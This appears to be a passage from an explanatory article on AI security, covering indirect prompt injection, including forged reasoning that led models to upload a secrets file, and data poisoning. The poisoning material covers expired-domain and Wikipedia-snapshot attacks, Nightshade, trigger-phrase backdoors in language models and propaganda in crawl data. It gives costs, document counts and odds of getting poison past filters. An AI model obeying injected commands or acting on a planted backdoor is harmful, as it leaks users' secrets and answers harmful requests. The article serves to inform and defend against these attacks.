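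Ye and colleagues infer that today's training teaches models to recognise known attacks, rather than to notice that a command comes from a source with no authority. One of their experiments supports this rather well. Most of the models obeyed an ordinary command on a web page to upload the secrets file at most 2% of the time, but every model obeyed at least 56% of the time when the researchers added forged reasoning to the same page. A model that ignored commands because they came from a web page should have ignored both versions.

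OpenAI's results with GPT-Red seem to suggest otherwise, since GPT-5.6 resists forged chains of thought far better than GPT-5.1 did. Ye and colleagues accept that the leading closed models now mostly resist their attack, but think the models do so by discounting text that doesn't quite sound like their own reasoning. If so, a better imitation might still work. The models would also have to partly discount their real reasoning, making it less useful to them and to anyone reading it to see why they did something.

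A falling success rate for a known attack doesn't show whether the model has learned about roles or just about that attack, because the rate would fall either way. Unfamiliar attacks are a better test, and so are probes of the newer models, which their makers could run. Even if Ye and colleagues are right about every current model, training might still work in future ones. Other researchers have proposed building the role into the numbers that represent each word, so that the model has a continuous signal of where the text came from. Ye and colleagues' paper doesn't show that such methods must fail.

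"Fully secure" is a very high standard, though. How often attacks succeed and what they can do matter more to someone deciding whether to use an assistant.

Tramèr, who had predicted a disaster in 2023, liked the paper but told Heaven that companies' combination of training and monitoring worked pretty well, in that "leading models are much harder to prompt-inject now". Tramèr was not sure this would be enough for highly sensitive uses.

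Independent tests from 2026 suggest that some leading models are more vulnerable to hidden instructions than others. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) included attacks that redirected privileged messages or inserted damaging admissions into legal filings. Indirect injections succeeded 9.5% or 12.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the software that ran the agent, but 58–59% of the time against GPT-5.4. In another test, which Ye and colleagues cite, GPT-5.4 failed 25% of the time. The gap between the two GPT-5.4 figures shows that a success rate from one set of attacks can't serve as a general measure of a model's security.

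The source of the text also matters. Of the five models tested in *LivePI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall attack success rate, 10.7%. None of the attacks hidden in documents on the user's computer worked on it, but two of the four that used links to code repositories did. All four repository attacks worked on each of the other models. The five models are older than GPT-6 Sol, which did well in OpenAI's own tests, so current models may well do better.

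The companies don't expect to solve the problem soon. Gavish (2026) wrote on behalf of Google's AI security team, in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, that it can't be solved once and then left alone. Ye advised organisations to stop trusting language models and assume that anything an agent does could be unsafe. In practice, that means relying more on Huckins's third defence and giving an agent access only to what its owner could safely let a stranger control.

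## Poisoned training data

A hidden instruction on a web page affects only the assistants that read the page. In data poisoning, a model is trained on the attacker's text or images, so the effect remains after the page is gone.

Developers collect far more material than people could check. A poisoned model may also pass ordinary tests, especially if the attacker has planted a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when it encounters a trigger such as an unusual phrase. Testers who don't know the phrase are unlikely to type it. If they find the problem, the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch.

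### What $60 would have bought

Before 2023, most researchers who studied poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), the study by Tramèr's team that Heikkilä reported, describes two ways an attacker could do this, one using expired web domains and the other using Wikipedia snapshots.

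Many large image data sets are lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures themselves. Maintainers publish them this way because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. By the time someone downloads the pictures, some of the domains have expired. Anyone who buys one can put a different picture at the old address, and people who download the data set later will get that picture with the original caption, even if the maintainers checked the original carefully.

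In 2023, an attacker could have spent $60 on enough domains to control 0.01% of either of two image data sets, LAION-400M or COYO-700M. That is about 41,000 of LAION-400M's 408 million images, or 75,000 of COYO-700M's 747 million.

An attack can work with far fewer. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on their own copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The model then misidentified a chosen picture 60% of the time. (They picked images whose domains would have cost $1,000 in total, so this test assumed a larger budget than $60.)

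The Wikipedia method relies on timing. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but AI developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. English Wikipedia made these twice a month, copying the articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. The researchers could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when an article would be copied. If an attacker edits the article just before then, the snapshot keeps the false text even after a volunteer corrects the live page. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, although Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried it on that scale.

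### What the researchers actually did

Heikkilä's April 2023 article in MIT Technology Review reads as if the team carried out both attacks. It reports that the researchers bought domains and put their own pictures on them, which large data sets then picked up, and that they could also change Wikipedia entries that were later included in a model's data set.

The researchers didn't poison any public data set. They bought six domains for each data set they monitored, but only to count how many people were still downloading it, and they returned an error message to anyone who requested a picture. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They didn't edit Wikipedia either, and based their estimate on records of other people's edits.

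The article was right that the attacks were cheap and practical, but wrong to describe them as having happened. The $60 figure applies to captioned pictures, so it is less relevant to chatbots than the article implies. The Wikipedia method is more relevant to language models.

Unlike prompt injection, these two weaknesses had fairly good fixes. Maintainers can publish a digital fingerprint of each image, so that downloaders can discard any image that has changed. The maintainers of six data sets adopted this after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. But harmless changes, such as resizing, also alter the fingerprint. In one data set from 2018, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Wikipedia could hold back each snapshot for a day, by which time editors would have reversed about 90% of the vandalism. Neither fix works for a general crawl of the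 web, where there is no trusted original to compare with.

### Nightshade and poisoning as protest

In October 2023, Heikkilä reported in MIT Technology Review on a more sympathetic use of data poisoning. Ben Zhao's team at the University of Chicago had built Nightshade, a tool that poisons training data to make it risky for AI companies to take artists' images. The companies had trained image generators on artists' work without asking. Some offered to leave artists out of future training if they opted out, but artists complained that this put the work on them and left the companies in control.

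*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) explains how the tool works. Suppose an artist uploads a picture of a dog. Nightshade changes the pixels slightly, so that the picture still looks like a dog to people, but an image model represents it internally much like a picture of a cat. The caption still says "dog", so a model that trains on enough of these pictures learns to draw cats when users ask for dogs.

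The team tested this by updating versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with 100,000 new images plus some poisoned ones. With 50 poisoned pictures of dogs, the model began drawing dogs with too many limbs, and with 300 it drew cats instead. About 100 images were enough to poison a typical subject, whereas putting the wrong captions on pictures took 500 to 1,000. The damage also spread to related words such as "puppy". When the team poisoned 250 subjects with 100 images each, the model got worse at drawing everything.

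These numbers probably make Nightshade look more powerful than it would be against a large company. Poisoning 250 subjects took 25,000 images, which is a lot compared with 100,000 clean ones. In a model the team trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed to corrupt a subject rose in proportion to the number of clean images of that subject, averaging about 2% of it. The Stable Diffusion models were originally trained on an average of 986,000 images per subject. If the same proportion held, an attacker would need about 20,000 poisoned images to corrupt one subject during the original training.

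Zhao acknowledged that people could misuse the tool, but told Heikkilä that they would need thousands of poisoned samples to do real damage to larger models. That requirement would make misuse harder, but it would also make it harder for artists to use the tool against those models.

A later objection is that companies can remove the poison. Researchers in Darmstadt, Cambridge and San Antonio developed LightShed, which detects and reverses Nightshade's changes, according to the University of Cambridge (2025). Shan and colleagues had argued that if a company could detect Nightshade images, it would still have to exclude them from training, which is what the artists wanted. LightShed weakens this argument because a company could clean the images and still train on them. By then, people had downloaded Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that disguises an artist's style, more than 8.8 million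 times, according to the LightShed team.

Other protesters object to AI itself. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) described a project that asks website owners to hide links to faulty code where AI companies' crawlers will collect it. The organisers consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity and want to damage it. Nobody knew how many sites would join in, or whether the companies could easily filter out the code.

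### How much repetition it takes

Heikkilä warned in an April 2023 article that repetition strengthens the effect of poisoning, and that enough examples could influence a model forever. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute later tested how many examples are enough.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, from scratch. They planted a harmless backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data.

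The backdoor didn't work reliably in any model with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

| Model size (parameters) | Standard training data (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
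| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Repetition matters, but there seems to be a threshold. Using 500 poisoned documents instead of 250 made the backdoor appear earlier in training, but it wasn't clearly stronger by the end. The effect depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, so developers can't rely on a bigger data set to dilute the poison.

Nightshade seems to scale differently, since it needs more poisoned images as the clean data grows. This is probably because those images have to outweigh all the real pictures of dogs, whereas an invented trigger phrase appears nowhere in the clean data, so nothing there contradicts what the model learns about it.

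Gibberish was convenient because the researchers could measure it without further training. It is still unclear whether 250 documents could teach a model something more dangerous, such as writing insecure code, or whether the number stays the same for models with far more than 13 billion parameters. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found more complex backdoors harder to plant.

Souly and colleagues did plant a more harmful backdoor later, during fine-tuning, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests that included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But an attacker would have to get those examples into the fine-tuning data, which is harder than putting up a web page. One way in is to poison data sets or models that developers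 download from others. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), warns that these could cause coding agents to run malicious code.

The study also didn't test whether a backdoor planted early would survive realistic safety training. Poisoning may not last forever. When Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened it.

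Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, taught small models to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. But a bias like this might fade more easily than a backdoor, because ordinary training never includes the backdoor's secret trigger. *Apertus* (2025) describes a more direct test by the developers of the open model Apertus, who put 50 harmless poisoned conversations into its early training data, twice each, to see whether the behaviour survives later training.

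An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments posted on web pages, using simulated comments to avoid disturbing real sites. About 3.4% of the pages in their sample had comments. Some 72% of planted comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5% of those got through the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through, though software could do the posting.

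### Has anyone done it?

Tramèr told Heikkilä that real poisoning attacks were only a matter of time. People have since attempted them. The best evidence that their material is reaching training data comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a think tank. It examined the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda, almost certainly in part to influence chatbots. Common Crawl, which many developers train on, held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

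That is still a tiny part of the archive, and developers filter it before training. DFRLab couldn't check whether a model had learned from the Pravda articles, because the training data for the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ended in December 2023. It tested the model on older propaganda instead. When given the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. But the model couldn't reproduce articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites.

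DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". This is true in the sense that a major model learned from state propaganda. But RT also publishes for human readers, so the article may not have been an attempt at poisoning. A model that can recite an article doesn't necessarily repeat its claims when asked about the subject. The findings don't show that anyone has deliberately changed a widely used chatbot's answers by poisoning its training data, and they include no case of a hidden backdoor.

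In many apparent cases of poisoning, the chatbot simply searched the web. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a reporter who put up a web page with a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Developers don't retrain their models that fast, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching. The same probably happened in a case described in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), in which pranksters got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that President Trump had died of rabies.

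A company can block a bad website from its chatbot's searches, but it can't easily remove what a model has already learned. Chatbots in search engines give people more reason to influence what a chatbot says, as Tramèr expected, but they also offer a much easier way to do it than poisoning training data. Someone who wants a chatbot to recommend a product can put up a page today, without waiting for the next model and hoping the page gets through the filters.
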